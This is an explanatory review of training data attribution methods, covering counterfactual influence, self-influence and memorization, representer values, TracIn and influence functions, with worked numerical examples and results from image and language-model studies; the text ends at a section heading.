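# Self-influence, counterfactual influence and representer points in training data attribution

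## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Training data attribution methods score each training example by how much it contributed to a given behaviour of a trained machine-learning model. The idea grew out of robust statistics, where researchers wanted to find individual observations that shift a regression line (Hammoudeh and Lowd, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, 2022). Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Current uses of attribution include debugging models, curating data, and working out credit and payment for data owners (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, *Under the Influence*, 2026).

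In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) examined an animal image classifier that labelled a photograph of an antelope as a deer. Anyone who wants to repair the model will ask which training images caused the mistake. Their method picked out four photographs that show antelopes but are labelled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. Training on such labels lowers the "antelope" score even though antelopes are in the picture, so the model gives low antelope scores to images that combine small antelopes with something large. Yeh and colleagues suggest removing such photographs or allowing a photograph to have several labels.

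Deleting the four photographs and retraining the classifier may well remove the error, but the method did not test that. It divided the finished model's antelope score among the training images. Defining "to blame" precisely requires some terms. The query example is the antelope photograph together with the output that someone wants to explain. A query example can also be a text that a language model generated, or one of the training examples.

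### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A neural network computes its outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters. Listed in a fixed order, they form the parameter vector θ, which has p entries; in large language models, p is in the billions. The loss L(z, θ) is a single number that measures the mismatch between the model's output on an example z and the labelled answer in z, so a lower loss is better. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. For a language model, the loss is usually the average cross-entropy over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text. The labelled answer may be wrong. If a photograph of an antelope is labelled "elephant", the loss is low when the model answers "elephant".

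The gradient of the loss, g = ∇L(z, θ), is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η g

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Real training averages the gradients of a small batch of examples at each step, and many training algorithms also rescale the result before they apply it. A checkpoint is a copy of θ that the developers saved at some point along the way.

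A step on one example also moves the loss on others. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, derive by how much. Let g₁ and g₂ be the loss gradients of two examples z₁ and z₂. After a small step on z₁, the loss on z₂ changes as follows:

L(z₂, θ − η g₁) − L(z₂, θ) ≈ −η g₁·g₂

Here g₁·g₂ is the dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The approximation holds for small steps because its error is of order η². A small step on z₁ also lowers the loss on z₂ if the dot product is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative.

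A model with two parameters and a learning rate of 0.01 will do for an illustration. Let g₁ = (3, 4).

- An example with gradient (4, 3) has a dot product of 24 with g₁, so a step on z₁ lowers its loss by about 0.24.
- An example with gradient (−3, 0) has a dot product of −9, and the same step raises its loss by about 0.09.
- On z₁ itself the loss falls by about 0.25, since g₁·g₁ = 25. That is the squared length of the gradient.

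The cosine of two gradients is their dot product divided by both their lengths. It keeps the dot product's sign but not its size, so the cosines in the list are 0.96, −0.6 and 1. This can be an advantage, because a dot product grows with the length of either gradient, and a few examples with very long gradients can top the ranking for every query. Sindlinger and colleagues scale their scores to a cosine for this reason, as does LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains the choice as a guard against ranking answers by their length, which affects the length of their gradients. But the cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1, so measuring how strongly an example acts on itself requires the dot product.

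The Hessian, H, is the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, averaged over all n training examples. It describes curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Its inverse appears in the formula of Koh and Liang, who read it as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training examples to the removal of one of them. Suppose the training loss has curvature 10 along one parameter and 0.1 along another. A small shift in the first parameter makes the model worse on the rest of the data, while the same shift in the second has much less effect. The inverse Hessian multiplies the first entry of a gradient by 0.1 and the second by 10, so an example whose gradient lies mostly along the second parameter gets the larger influence. For a network with a million parameters the matrix has a trillion entries, so in practice people approximate it.

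### What "mattered" can mean

The most common reading is: what would change if this example were gone? *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) calls this the canonical formulation of data attribution. The quantity that answers it is counterfactual influence. For a training example z and a query example q,

influence of z on q = expected performance on q after training with z − expected performance on q after training without z

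The word "expected" is needed because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses that two runs on the same dataset can therefore yield different models. The direct way to measure the quantity is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without z and comparing the results.

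Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that influence has no definite value until we specify the behaviour, the intervention on the example and the training process that follows. Deleting a photograph and correcting its label, for example, are different interventions. Training from scratch may also give a different answer from training the finished model for a few more steps.

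Self-influence measures how much a model's handling of an example depends on having trained on that same example. It is the quantity above with the training example as the query. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) uses it as the definition of memorization. A model that has never seen a particular photograph of an ordinary elephant will most likely still label it "elephant", so the photograph's self-influence is close to zero. An antelope photograph labeled "elephant" has high self-influence, because a model is unlikely to reproduce that label unless it trained on it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applies the definition to documents. A text with many near-duplicates in the training data scores low, since the model can learn it from the remaining copies.

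Counterfactual memorization and gradient self-influence are two ways of computing self-influence. The first compares models trained with and without a given example. The second is an estimate based on the squared length of the example's gradient, taken at one checkpoint or summed over several.

The antelope case belongs to another reading of the question, which is how the trained model's output divides among its training examples, without involving a second model. Yeh and colleagues prove a representer theorem showing that, if the final layer is suitably trained, each class score is exactly a sum with one term per training example. Each term is a representer value, and training examples with large positive or negative values are representer points for that output. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) uses a different decomposition but also distinguishes a question about a fixed model from a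 question about what removal and retraining would do.

The answers can differ. Suppose the training set holds two nearly identical copies of a photograph with elephants and antelopes. Deleting one may barely change the antelope score, because the remaining copy has the same effect on the model. Yet both copies can have large negative values when the score is divided among the training examples.

| Quantity | Takes in | Returns | Costs |
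|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual influence (what would change if the example were gone?) | Training set, training procedure, a training example, a query example | Expected change in performance on the query example | n + 1 training runs for one comparison per example, and many more to average out chance |
| Self-influence (how far does the model's handling of the example depend on having seen it?) | The same, without a separate query example | One number per training example | The same by retraining; by gradients, one gradient per example and checkpoint |
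| Representer values (how does the output divide among the examples?) | One trained model with a suitable final layer, all training examples, a query example | One number per training example and class, which add up to the class score | One fitting of the final layer, then one dot product of final-layer inputs per training example and query |

### Signs and names

In this report, a positive score means that including the training example helps the model on the query example. Not all published formulas follow this convention, partly because they measure different things. Feldman and Zhang measure accuracy, where higher is better, so they subtract the accuracy without the example from the accuracy with it. Hammoudeh and Lowd use loss, where lower is better, so they subtract the loss with the example from the loss without it. For instance, if leaving out a photograph raises the loss on the query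 from 0.5 to 0.8, its influence is +0.3.

Koh and Liang's formula gives the rate at which the loss on the query changes as the training example gains weight, so a helpful example gets a negative score. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) keeps this convention, while Sindlinger and colleagues reverse it. Scoring a training example against itself can help show which convention unfamiliar code uses. A plain gradient dot product then gives a squared length, which cannot be negative. Placing an inverse Hessian between the gradients doesn't change this if the Hessian is positive definite (the loss curves upward in every direction). Negative self-scores are therefore a fairly reliable sign that the code follows Koh and Liang's convention.

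The choice of measure also affects which changes show up in a score. Accuracy on a single query changes only when the model's answer switches between right and wrong, whereas the loss also changes with the model's confidence. Yeh and colleagues point out that where the loss is flat, any influence score based on it can shrink to nearly zero. They use the raw class scores, before conversion into probabilities. For language models, Zhang and colleagues use the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly.

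Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call a training example with positive influence a proponent and one with negative influence an opponent. Koh and Liang use "helpful" and "harmful" for the same distinction. Garima and colleagues wanted more neutral words because the query itself may be mislabelled, in which case a "helpful" example moves the model towards a mistake.

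Yeh and colleagues use the terms "excitatory" and "inhibitory", which Hammoudeh and Lowd list as synonyms for proponents and opponents. But the terms describe a training example's effect on an output, not on the loss. Garima and colleagues accept the translation when the model classifies the query correctly and reverse it when the model gets the query wrong. In the antelope case, a training image that raises the score for "deer" is excitatory for the model's answer but an opponent with respect to the true label, since a higher deer score means a higher loss. The four photographs of the opening case lower the score for "antelope", so they are inhibitory for the right answer and probably opponents too. This isn't certain because the cross-entropy loss depends on how the antelope score compares with all the others. An image that lowers the antelope score slightly and the deer score a great deal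 reduces the loss.

### The cost of leaving one out

Leave-one-out retraining assumes very little about the model, and its result is easy to understand. It is also practical for some simple models. Hammoudeh and Lowd mention that an efficient exact method exists for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which classify an input by looking up the most similar training examples. Retraining is much less practical for a neural network, because a set of 50,000 images requires 50,001 training runs, one on the full set and one with each image left out.

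Randomness in training multiplies the number of runs needed. Removing one image among 50,000 usually has a small effect, and a single pair of models may differ more because of their random starting points than because of the missing image. Feldman and Zhang calculate that an estimate with standard deviation σ requires on the order of 1/σ² runs for every example. With σ = 0.1, that is about a hundred runs per image, or some five million in all. Most research groups cannot train a large language model from scratch even one additional time.

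Researchers therefore rely on estimates. Influence functions and TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, use gradients from a completed training run instead of retraining. Feldman and Zhang still retrain, but they leave out a random part of the data each time, so every model provides evidence about every example.

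## Measuring counterfactual influence by retraining on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang define influence through the probability that a model labels the query correctly. Let S be a training set of n examples, A the training procedure, and q a query made up of an image x and its label y. Running A on S gives a model h, which varies from run to run. The influence of training example i on q is

infl(i, q) = P[h(x) = y after training on S] − P[h(x) = y after training on S without i]

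If 90% of the models trained on everything label the query correctly, but only 60% of those trained without example i do, the influence is 0.3. Memorization is the case where the query is example i itself:

mem(i) = infl(i, i)

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) restate this definition in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* and call the effect of one training example on another "cross-influence". They use the definition to distinguish undoing the effect of particular examples from removing a whole concept that those examples illustrate, since both tasks are called "unlearning".

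### One set of models for all examples

Estimating the second probability in the definition requires training a separate batch of models for each example. A single run only shows whether one model gets the query right, and the share of right answers among k runs has a standard deviation of up to 0.5/√k. Reducing this to σ therefore takes about 1/σ² runs per example, or n/σ² in total.

Feldman and Zhang instead train each model on a random subset of m examples. If m is 70% of n, any given photograph is in the training data of about 70% of the models and missing from the rest. Comparing these two groups gives an estimate for that photograph, and dividing the same models differently gives an estimate for the next one. The algorithm has five steps:

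1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each with m examples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each training example i, take the models whose subset contained i and compute the share that label i correctly. Subtract the same share among the models whose subset did not contain i. The result is the estimate of mem(i).
4. For each training example i and each test example j, repeat the calculation with the models' answers on j. The result is the estimate of infl(i, j).
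5. Return both sets of estimates.

Suppose that we train ten models, and seven of their ten subsets contain the antelope photograph labelled "elephant". Six of the seven models trained on the photograph answer "elephant" when they see it, and none of the other three does. The estimated memorization is 6/7 − 0, or about 0.86. On a correctly labelled test photograph of an antelope, two of the seven models and two of the other three are right. The estimated influence is 2/7 − 2/3, or about −0.38, which would make the mislabelled photograph an opponent. But ten models are far too few, because one different answer in the group of three would move either estimate by 0.33.

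All the training happens in step 2. The later steps need only two tables of ones and zeros. One records which subsets contain each example, and the other records which models label each image correctly. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. With 4,000 models, its two tables take up about 55 megabytes. Anyone who keeps the models can add a new query later by running each model on it once.

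### How large the error can be

Let p be the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n. Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error of each estimate is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

The first two terms come from the limited number of models in each group. The last one covers the unlikely case that a group ends up with far fewer models than expected. For 70% subsets p is 0.3, so 4,000 models give

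1/1,200 + 1/2,800 + e^(−75)/2 ≈ 0.00083 + 0.00036 + 0 ≈ 0.0012

Taking the square root gives a standard deviation of at most about 0.035. With the 2,000 models used for ImageNet, the limit is about 0.049.

The proof uses the fact that adding example i to m − 1 randomly chosen others gives the same distribution as drawing m examples at random and keeping only the draws that contain i, so there is no need to draw subsets specifically for i.

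The bound is also looser than it needs to be. The proof assumes that half the models are trained on subsets of size m and half on subsets of size m − 1, and that each group could be as small as half its expected size. Each assumption doubles the bound on the squared error. In practice, Feldman and Zhang train every model on m examples, since one image more or less among 35,000 barely matters. With 2,800 models in one group and 1,200 in the other, the standard deviation is then at most √(1/11,200 + 1/4,800), or about 0.017. Leaving out one image at a time would take about 840 runs per image to reach the same precision, or about 42 million runs for CIFAR-100.

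Small errors still matter in a search for the largest scores. CIFAR-100 has five million pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, and the top-scoring pairs will tend to be ones whose influence was overestimated. Feldman and Zhang call a pair high-influence if both images have the same label, the training image has a memorization of at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image is at least 0.15. To check the threshold, they made the selection twice, each time with 2,000 new models. The two lists contained 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list appeared in the other. A score just above the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a particular pair is high-influence, though the list as a whole is fairly stable.

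### Subset size, number of models and measure of performance

Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the effect of removing an example from the full training set, but leave fewer models trained without it. With 95% subsets, only 200 of 4,000 models would be trained without a given image. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% subsets as a compromise.

The subset size also changes what the score means. The algorithm estimates infl_m, the average effect of adding example i to m − 1 random others. This can differ from the effect of removing i from the complete set, partly because models trained on less data are weaker and a single example often contributes more to them. On CIFAR-100, the models trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3% test accuracy, compared with 75.9% for a model trained on all of it.

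The difference is easy to calculate for duplicates. Suppose the training set contains c identical copies of an image, and training on one copy has the same effect as training on all of them. Adding a copy then matters only if the subset contains none of the others. If each subset holds a fraction r of the data, the chance of this is about (1 − r)^(c−1). The table gives the share of the image's effect that each copy receives.

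| Copies in the training set | Removal from the full set | 70% subsets | 50% subsets | 25% subsets | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Real near-duplicates are not fully interchangeable. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) found that, with 50% subsets and five versions of each text, self-influence fell about threefold, rather than the sixteenfold expected if the versions were interchangeable.

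The last column needs some explanation. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint result among the participants. Let the training examples join the training set one at a time in random order, and credit each with the change in performance when it arrives, averaged over all orders. An example is equally likely to arrive at any position, so its Shapley value is the average of infl_m over all subset sizes:

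Shapley(i, q) = (1/n) × [infl_1(i, q) + infl_2(i, q) + … + infl_n(i, q)]

Feldman and Zhang remark that their score for m = n/2 is closely related to the Shapley value, because a random subset of a large dataset nearly always contains about half of it. But averaging over all subsets with equal weight gives the Banzhaf value, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size, including very small subsets and nearly complete ones. The difference matters when dividing credit or payment among data owners. The Shapley values of the five copies in the table add up to the whole effect of the image, while their scores from 50% subsets add up to less than a third of it.

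The number of models to train depends on the size of the effects of interest and on how much results vary by chance between training runs. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this chance variation by training several models on the same subset and dividing the variance among them by the variance that comes from changing the subset. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, the ratio for the median query was 3.43, so chance caused more variance than the choice of subset. The ratio was 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering dataset and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Repeating runs on the same subset averages out only the noise from chance in training. In the subset method, the presence or absence of all the other examples also adds noise, so it is better to use each additional run on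 a new subset.

Feldman and Zhang measure performance by whether the model's answers are right or wrong, which keeps every score between −1 and 1. Meeus and colleagues use the loss, which has no upper limit, so a self-influence of 1.4 in their study is not comparable to a memorization of 0.9 on CIFAR-100.

### The long-tail theory and the image experiments

Feldman and Zhang developed the method to test an explanation of why neural networks memorize. Standard training fits 95 to 100% of the training labels, including obviously wrong ones, even when accuracy on new images is much lower. According to the usual account of generalization, fitting outliers and labelling errors doesn't help, so a well-tuned training procedure should avoid it.

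Feldman proposed the long-tail theory as an answer in 2019. In his mathematical model, the data are a mixture of many subpopulations. Some are common, but the rare ones together make up a large part of the data. The subpopulations are so different that a model can't do well on one without having seen a member of it. Many of the rare ones have just one representative in the training set, and a model that doesn't fit that example will fail on similar examples later. The training procedure can't fit only the useful examples, because a lone representative of a rare subpopulation can be statistically indistinguishable from an outlier or a labelling error, so it has to fit them all to get close to the best possible accuracy.

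The small gains from fitting rare subpopulations can add up. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 subpopulations each make up one in 50,000 images. Fitting one of them raises test accuracy by at most 0.002 percentage points, but together they account for a fifth of all images. About 3,700 of them would appear exactly once in a training set of 50,000 images.

If the theory is right, memorized examples should be common and useful, and many should strongly raise accuracy on particular test examples that no other training example influences much. Feldman and Zhang tested these predictions on CIFAR-100, ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories) and MNIST (handwritten digits), with MNIST serving mainly as an easy comparison.

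On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the memorized 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, and removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The gap is modest, but if memorized examples were mostly useless, as an older view held, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

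The search for high-influence pairs gave these results:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of all test images | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depend strongly on a single training image, as the theory predicts.

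Feldman and Zhang then trained 100 new models on the full CIFAR-100 training set and 100 without the training images in the pairs, which make up at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Without them, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those 888 images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so removing the training images barely reduced accuracy on the other test images.

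The removal experiment is also the best evidence that the scores carry over from random subsets to the full dataset. The paper calls the estimates "essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out influences", but a direct comparison would require the leave-one-out runs that Feldman and Zhang consider infeasible even for MNIST. In the removal experiment, new models trained on nearly all the training data did worse on the predicted test images. This confirms the scores for the group as a whole, but not for each pair.

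Near-duplicates weaken some of the evidence for the theory. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Feldman and Zhang attribute this to how the datasets were collected, and it is especially common in CIFAR-100. In such cases memorization helps partly because the test set repeats the training set, so these pairs provide little evidence about rare subpopulations in the world. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated photographs. The experiments therefore give good evidence that memorizing unusual examples is useful on these datasets, but the claim that it is necessary is still a result about Feldman's mathematical model.

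The scores are also fairly consistent across network architectures. Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 estimates with three other architectures and found strong agreement about which examples were memorized and which pairs had high influence. Architectures disagreed more when their accuracies were further apart.

If the theory is correct, techniques that limit memorization will most harm groups with few examples in the data. Feldman and Zhang expect model compression to do this, and they cite earlier work that found the same for differentially private training, which formally limits the effect of any single example.

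### Counterfactual memorization in language models

Zhang and colleagues carried the method over to text. Where Feldman and Zhang treat random subsets as an approximation to removal from the full dataset, this study builds them into the definition:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained on random subsets with x − average performance on x of models trained on random subsets without x

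Performance is per-token accuracy, the share of correctly predicted tokens, and the model receives the true text up to each point.

Zhang and colleagues studied three English corpora: RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and Wiki40B (Wikipedia). For each corpus, they took the first 2^21 documents, about 2.1 million, and trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, training each on a random 25% of the documents. A given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300.

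Loading tools for large text corpora usually read documents in order and can't fetch a scattered list of them, so Zhang and colleagues chose the subsets by hashing. They used a hash function to assign each document's index to one of four buckets, effectively at random, and trained on one bucket. They used a different hash function for each model. The subsets varied slightly in size but otherwise behaved like properly random ones.

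The models trained for 60 passes over their data, far more than is usual for large language models, and began to overfit after about five. Memorization grew with the number of passes, so the scores overstate how much a model would memorize in an ordinary training run, though they still show which texts are easiest to memorize.

Text required far fewer models than images. Zhang and colleagues divided the 400 models into separate groups, ranked the documents within each group and compared the rankings. Small groups gave unstable rankings, but at 96 models per group the rank correlation was already levelling off near 1. The ranking from 192 models had a correlation of at least 0.992 with the ranking from all 400, although this figure is inflated because the 192 were among the 400. One likely reason text needs fewer models is that a document's score averages over many tokens, so each run gives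 more information than a single right or wrong answer.

Per-token accuracy has little room to change when it is already close to 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues also tried a logit scale, which stretches both ends of the range. The rank correlation between the two versions was between 0.90 and 0.95, so they kept plain accuracy, which is easier to read.

#### Which texts the models memorize

Unconventional text had the highest memorization scores in RealNews. A news item in capital letters from 1937 scored 0.65, and a recipe scored 0.58. Reports of specific events scored lower, such as one about a suspended school student at 0.28. Automatically written notices about stock options, which differ only in company names and figures, scored about 0.04.

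Memorization scores peaked for documents of intermediate difficulty, where training on them made the most difference. The hardest documents, often badly formatted or in other languages, had low scores because even the models trained on them predicted them poorly.

Repetition lowers a document's counterfactual memorization score. Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Measures based on finding training text in a model's output rise with repetition, since models reproduce frequently repeated text more often. A low counterfactual score therefore doesn't mean that a model is unlikely to repeat a passage.

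#### From memorized texts to their influence

Zhang and colleagues used the same models to measure the influence of each training document on texts held out for validation. Most validation texts received almost no influence from any single document. In RealNews, the exceptions followed a clear pattern:

- At 0.378, the two texts were identical. The web addresses differed only in "http" and "https". The training document's memorization was also 0.378, as it should be when the query is the same text.
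- At 0.121, two websites carried almost the same agency report about a book by Pope Benedict XVI.
- At 0.067, two reports described the same ice hockey game in slightly different words.
- At 0.036, two reports covered the same recall of turkey meat, one in much more detail than the other.
- Below 0.02, Zhang and colleagues saw no connection between the texts, so such scores are best treated as noise.

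Pairs of texts with low influence scores can also closely resemble each other. Some of these pairs came from the same template, and many similar training documents shared the effect, so the influence of any one was small.

A document generally needed high memorization to strongly influence any validation text, but above a memorization of about 0.4, the largest influence a document had dropped considerably. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these highly memorized documents are poor text. For example, a model has to memorize a page of greyhound racing results to predict it, but the page contains little that helps with anything else. The measurements can also miss useful information in a document, because the validation set is much smaller than the training set and may contain no related text. High self-influence therefore does not reliably indicate which documents affect a model's behaviour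 on other text.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to generated text, using 24,576 published articles written by Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on all of RealNews. The largest influences were about half as large as those on validation texts. One of the stronger cases, with an influence of 0.18, was a generated bulletin of exchange rates in Azerbaijan that closely followed the template of a training document. The scores are based on how well the 400 small models predict Grover's articles, so they are only indirect evidence about why Grover generated them.

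### The scale of retraining in 2025 and 2026

Both studies used models that are small by present standards, but training them still took a lot of computation. Feldman and Zhang report that their CIFAR-100 models took 90 seconds per pass through the data and trained for 160 passes. That is about four hours per model on one graphics processor, or 16,000 processor-hours for 4,000 models. Their ImageNet models took about 50 hours each on eight processors, or about 800,000 processor-hours for 2,000 models. They tried to save time by retraining only the last layer on each subset, but this missed nearly all the memorized examples.

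Later studies have used larger language models, often with much less data. Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of a set of 1,500 question-answer pairs. This was enough to measure the influence of every record on every other.

The largest experiment of this design tested how reliably an attacker can tell whether a text was in a model's training data. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models from scratch, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. In the largest setting, each model saw a random 50 million of 100 million web texts. Most of their experiments used 128 models per setting. They did not report influence scores, but their models also divide into those that saw a given text and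 those that did not.

Most studies of attribution itself are smaller. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, fine-tunes GPT-2 400 times to check the scores of four methods. Vary and colleagues, whose largest language model is also GPT-2, write that the cost of retraining "limits evaluation to small scales".

With larger models, researchers have to accept far fewer runs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) applies counterfactual memorization to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. Because retraining takes so much compute, the paper leaves each pair of answers out of only five runs. If each result is simply right or wrong, the average over those five runs has a standard deviation of up to 0.22, and the paper warns of large variance.

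In the extreme case, only two models are compared. *TRAP* (2026), a study of privacy in language models, points out that two models trained in the same way on random halves of a dataset give an estimate that is correct on average but noisy. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, with the same stage run without the document in question. The stage covers about 12.2 million chunks of text. Such a comparison measures the influence of the documents left out, but gives no scores for the millions that remained in both runs.

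## Estimating influence from gradient similarity

Training a model takes thousands of small steps, and the gradients at each step can be used to predict how that step changes the loss on any query. TracIn adds up these changes over the whole run. Influence functions start from the finished model and estimate how it would change if one training example had less weight. Both methods multiply the loss gradient of a training example by that of the query.

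### TracIn: adding up the training steps

Suppose that each training step uses a single example. Step t moves the parameters from θ_t to θ_{t+1}, and the loss on the query q changes as a result. Garima and colleagues credit the whole change to the example used in that step. The ideal score of a training example z is the total over all steps that used it:

TracInIdeal(z, q) = sum over steps t on z of [L(q, θ_t) − L(q, θ_{t+1})]

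For instance, let a model train for three steps, on z₁, on z₂ and on z₁ again, while the loss on the query goes from 2.3 to 1.9, then 2.0, then 1.4. The score of z₁ is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, and the score of z₂ is −0.1. Together they make 0.9, the total drop in loss. The same holds for any run, because each step belongs to exactly one example and the losses in between cancel:

sum of TracInIdeal(z, q) over all training examples z = L(q, θ_0) − L(q, θ_T)

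In TracIn's idealized form, the influences of all training examples on a test example sum to L(θ_0) − L(θ_T), the reduction in the test example's loss, where θ_0 and θ_T are the parameters before and after training. Leave-one-out influence doesn't have this property. It can give two copies of a photograph no credit, because removing one leaves the other in the training set. TracIn credits each copy for the steps that used it, which Pruthi and colleagues regard as an advantage.

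The ideal score is impractical because someone would have to choose the query before training and measure its loss at every step. The first-order approximation replaces each measured change with the learning rate times a gradient dot product:

TracIn(z, q) = sum over steps t on z of η_t ∇L(z, θ_t)·∇L(q, θ_t)

These scores only approximately add up to the drop in loss. Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on MNIST with a 240,000-parameter network. Across all training steps and 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

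Real training steps use a batch of b examples. The exact change in loss is then a joint result of the whole batch, with no obvious way to divide it. The first-order change is easy to divide, because the gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients. Each example receives its own term:

TracIn(z, q) = (1/b) × sum over steps t whose batch contains z of η_t ∇L(z, θ_t)·∇L(q, θ_t)

This formula still needs the parameters at every step. The practical version uses k saved checkpoints instead, where θ_i now stands for the parameters at checkpoint i:

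TracInCP(z, q) = η_1 ∇L(z, θ_1)·∇L(q, θ_1) + … + η_k ∇L(z, θ_k)·∇L(q, θ_k)

The derivation assumes that training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate, and that the gradients change little between the visit and the next checkpoint. It also drops the constant 1/b, which doesn't affect the ranking. Few applications meet these conditions. On ImageNet, Garima and colleagues used three checkpoints from a run of 90 passes through the data, so the formula included only three of the 90 visits to each example. The size of such a score means little on its own, though the ranking can still be useful.

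The checkpoint formula also ignores the order in which the run visited the examples. Garima and colleagues see this as an improvement on the ideal score, since another run would use another order. But the formula doesn't record whether training used z. It gives any text or image with a gradient a score that estimates the effect it would have had if training had visited it at the checkpoints. A high score is therefore no evidence that an example was in the training data.

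### Influence functions: following the optimum

Koh and Liang start from parameters θ̂ that minimize the average training loss, R(θ). They give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that the minimum moves to new parameters θ̂_ε, which minimize R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The influence function follows in four steps:

1. The gradient is zero at the new minimum, so ∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ̂_ε) = 0.
2. Let Δ = θ̂_ε − θ̂ be the shift in the parameters. The gradient of R was zero at the old minimum, so after a small shift it is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian. The other term is about εg_z, where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z at θ̂.
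3. Solving HΔ + εg_z ≈ 0 gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g_z.
4. The loss on the query changes by about g_q·Δ, which is −ε g_q·H⁻¹g_z.

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. The resulting rise in the query's loss is the estimated influence:

influence of z on q ≈ (1/n) g_q·H⁻¹g_z

Without the inverse Hessian, the influence function would be a plain gradient dot product at one checkpoint, up to a constant. Including the inverse Hessian can reverse the sign. For example, suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the gradients are g_z = (3, 1) and g_q = (4, −1). The plain dot product is 12 − 1 = 11, so z looks like a proponent. With the inverse Hessian, the result is 1.2 − 10 = −8.8. A single training step on z would lower the query's loss, mainly through the first parameter. But the rest of the data tightly constrains that parameter,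 so giving z more weight moves the optimum mostly along the second parameter, which raises the query's loss.

Koh and Liang found this effect in a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 counted as helpful for a test image of a 7, and every 1 as harmful. With the inverse Hessian, many of the 7s counted as harmful. One of them was so different from the test image, according to the model, that its "7" label made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7.

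The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction. Neural networks usually break these assumptions because training stops early and the loss may curve downward in some directions, where the inverse Hessian gives terms of the wrong sign. Koh and Liang handle this by damping, which adds a constant λ to every curvature. A large λ makes the weighting nearly uniform, so the score approaches a plain dot product. For a small network that had not converged, their damped estimates still had a correlation of 0.86 with retraining results.

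The estimate is also less reliable for groups of examples, because removing many at once can move the optimum a long way. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, therefore add a second-order term, which improved the match with retraining for linear models. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that related examples may have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, so adding up individual scores can greatly underestimate the group's influence.

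#### Avoiding the full Hessian

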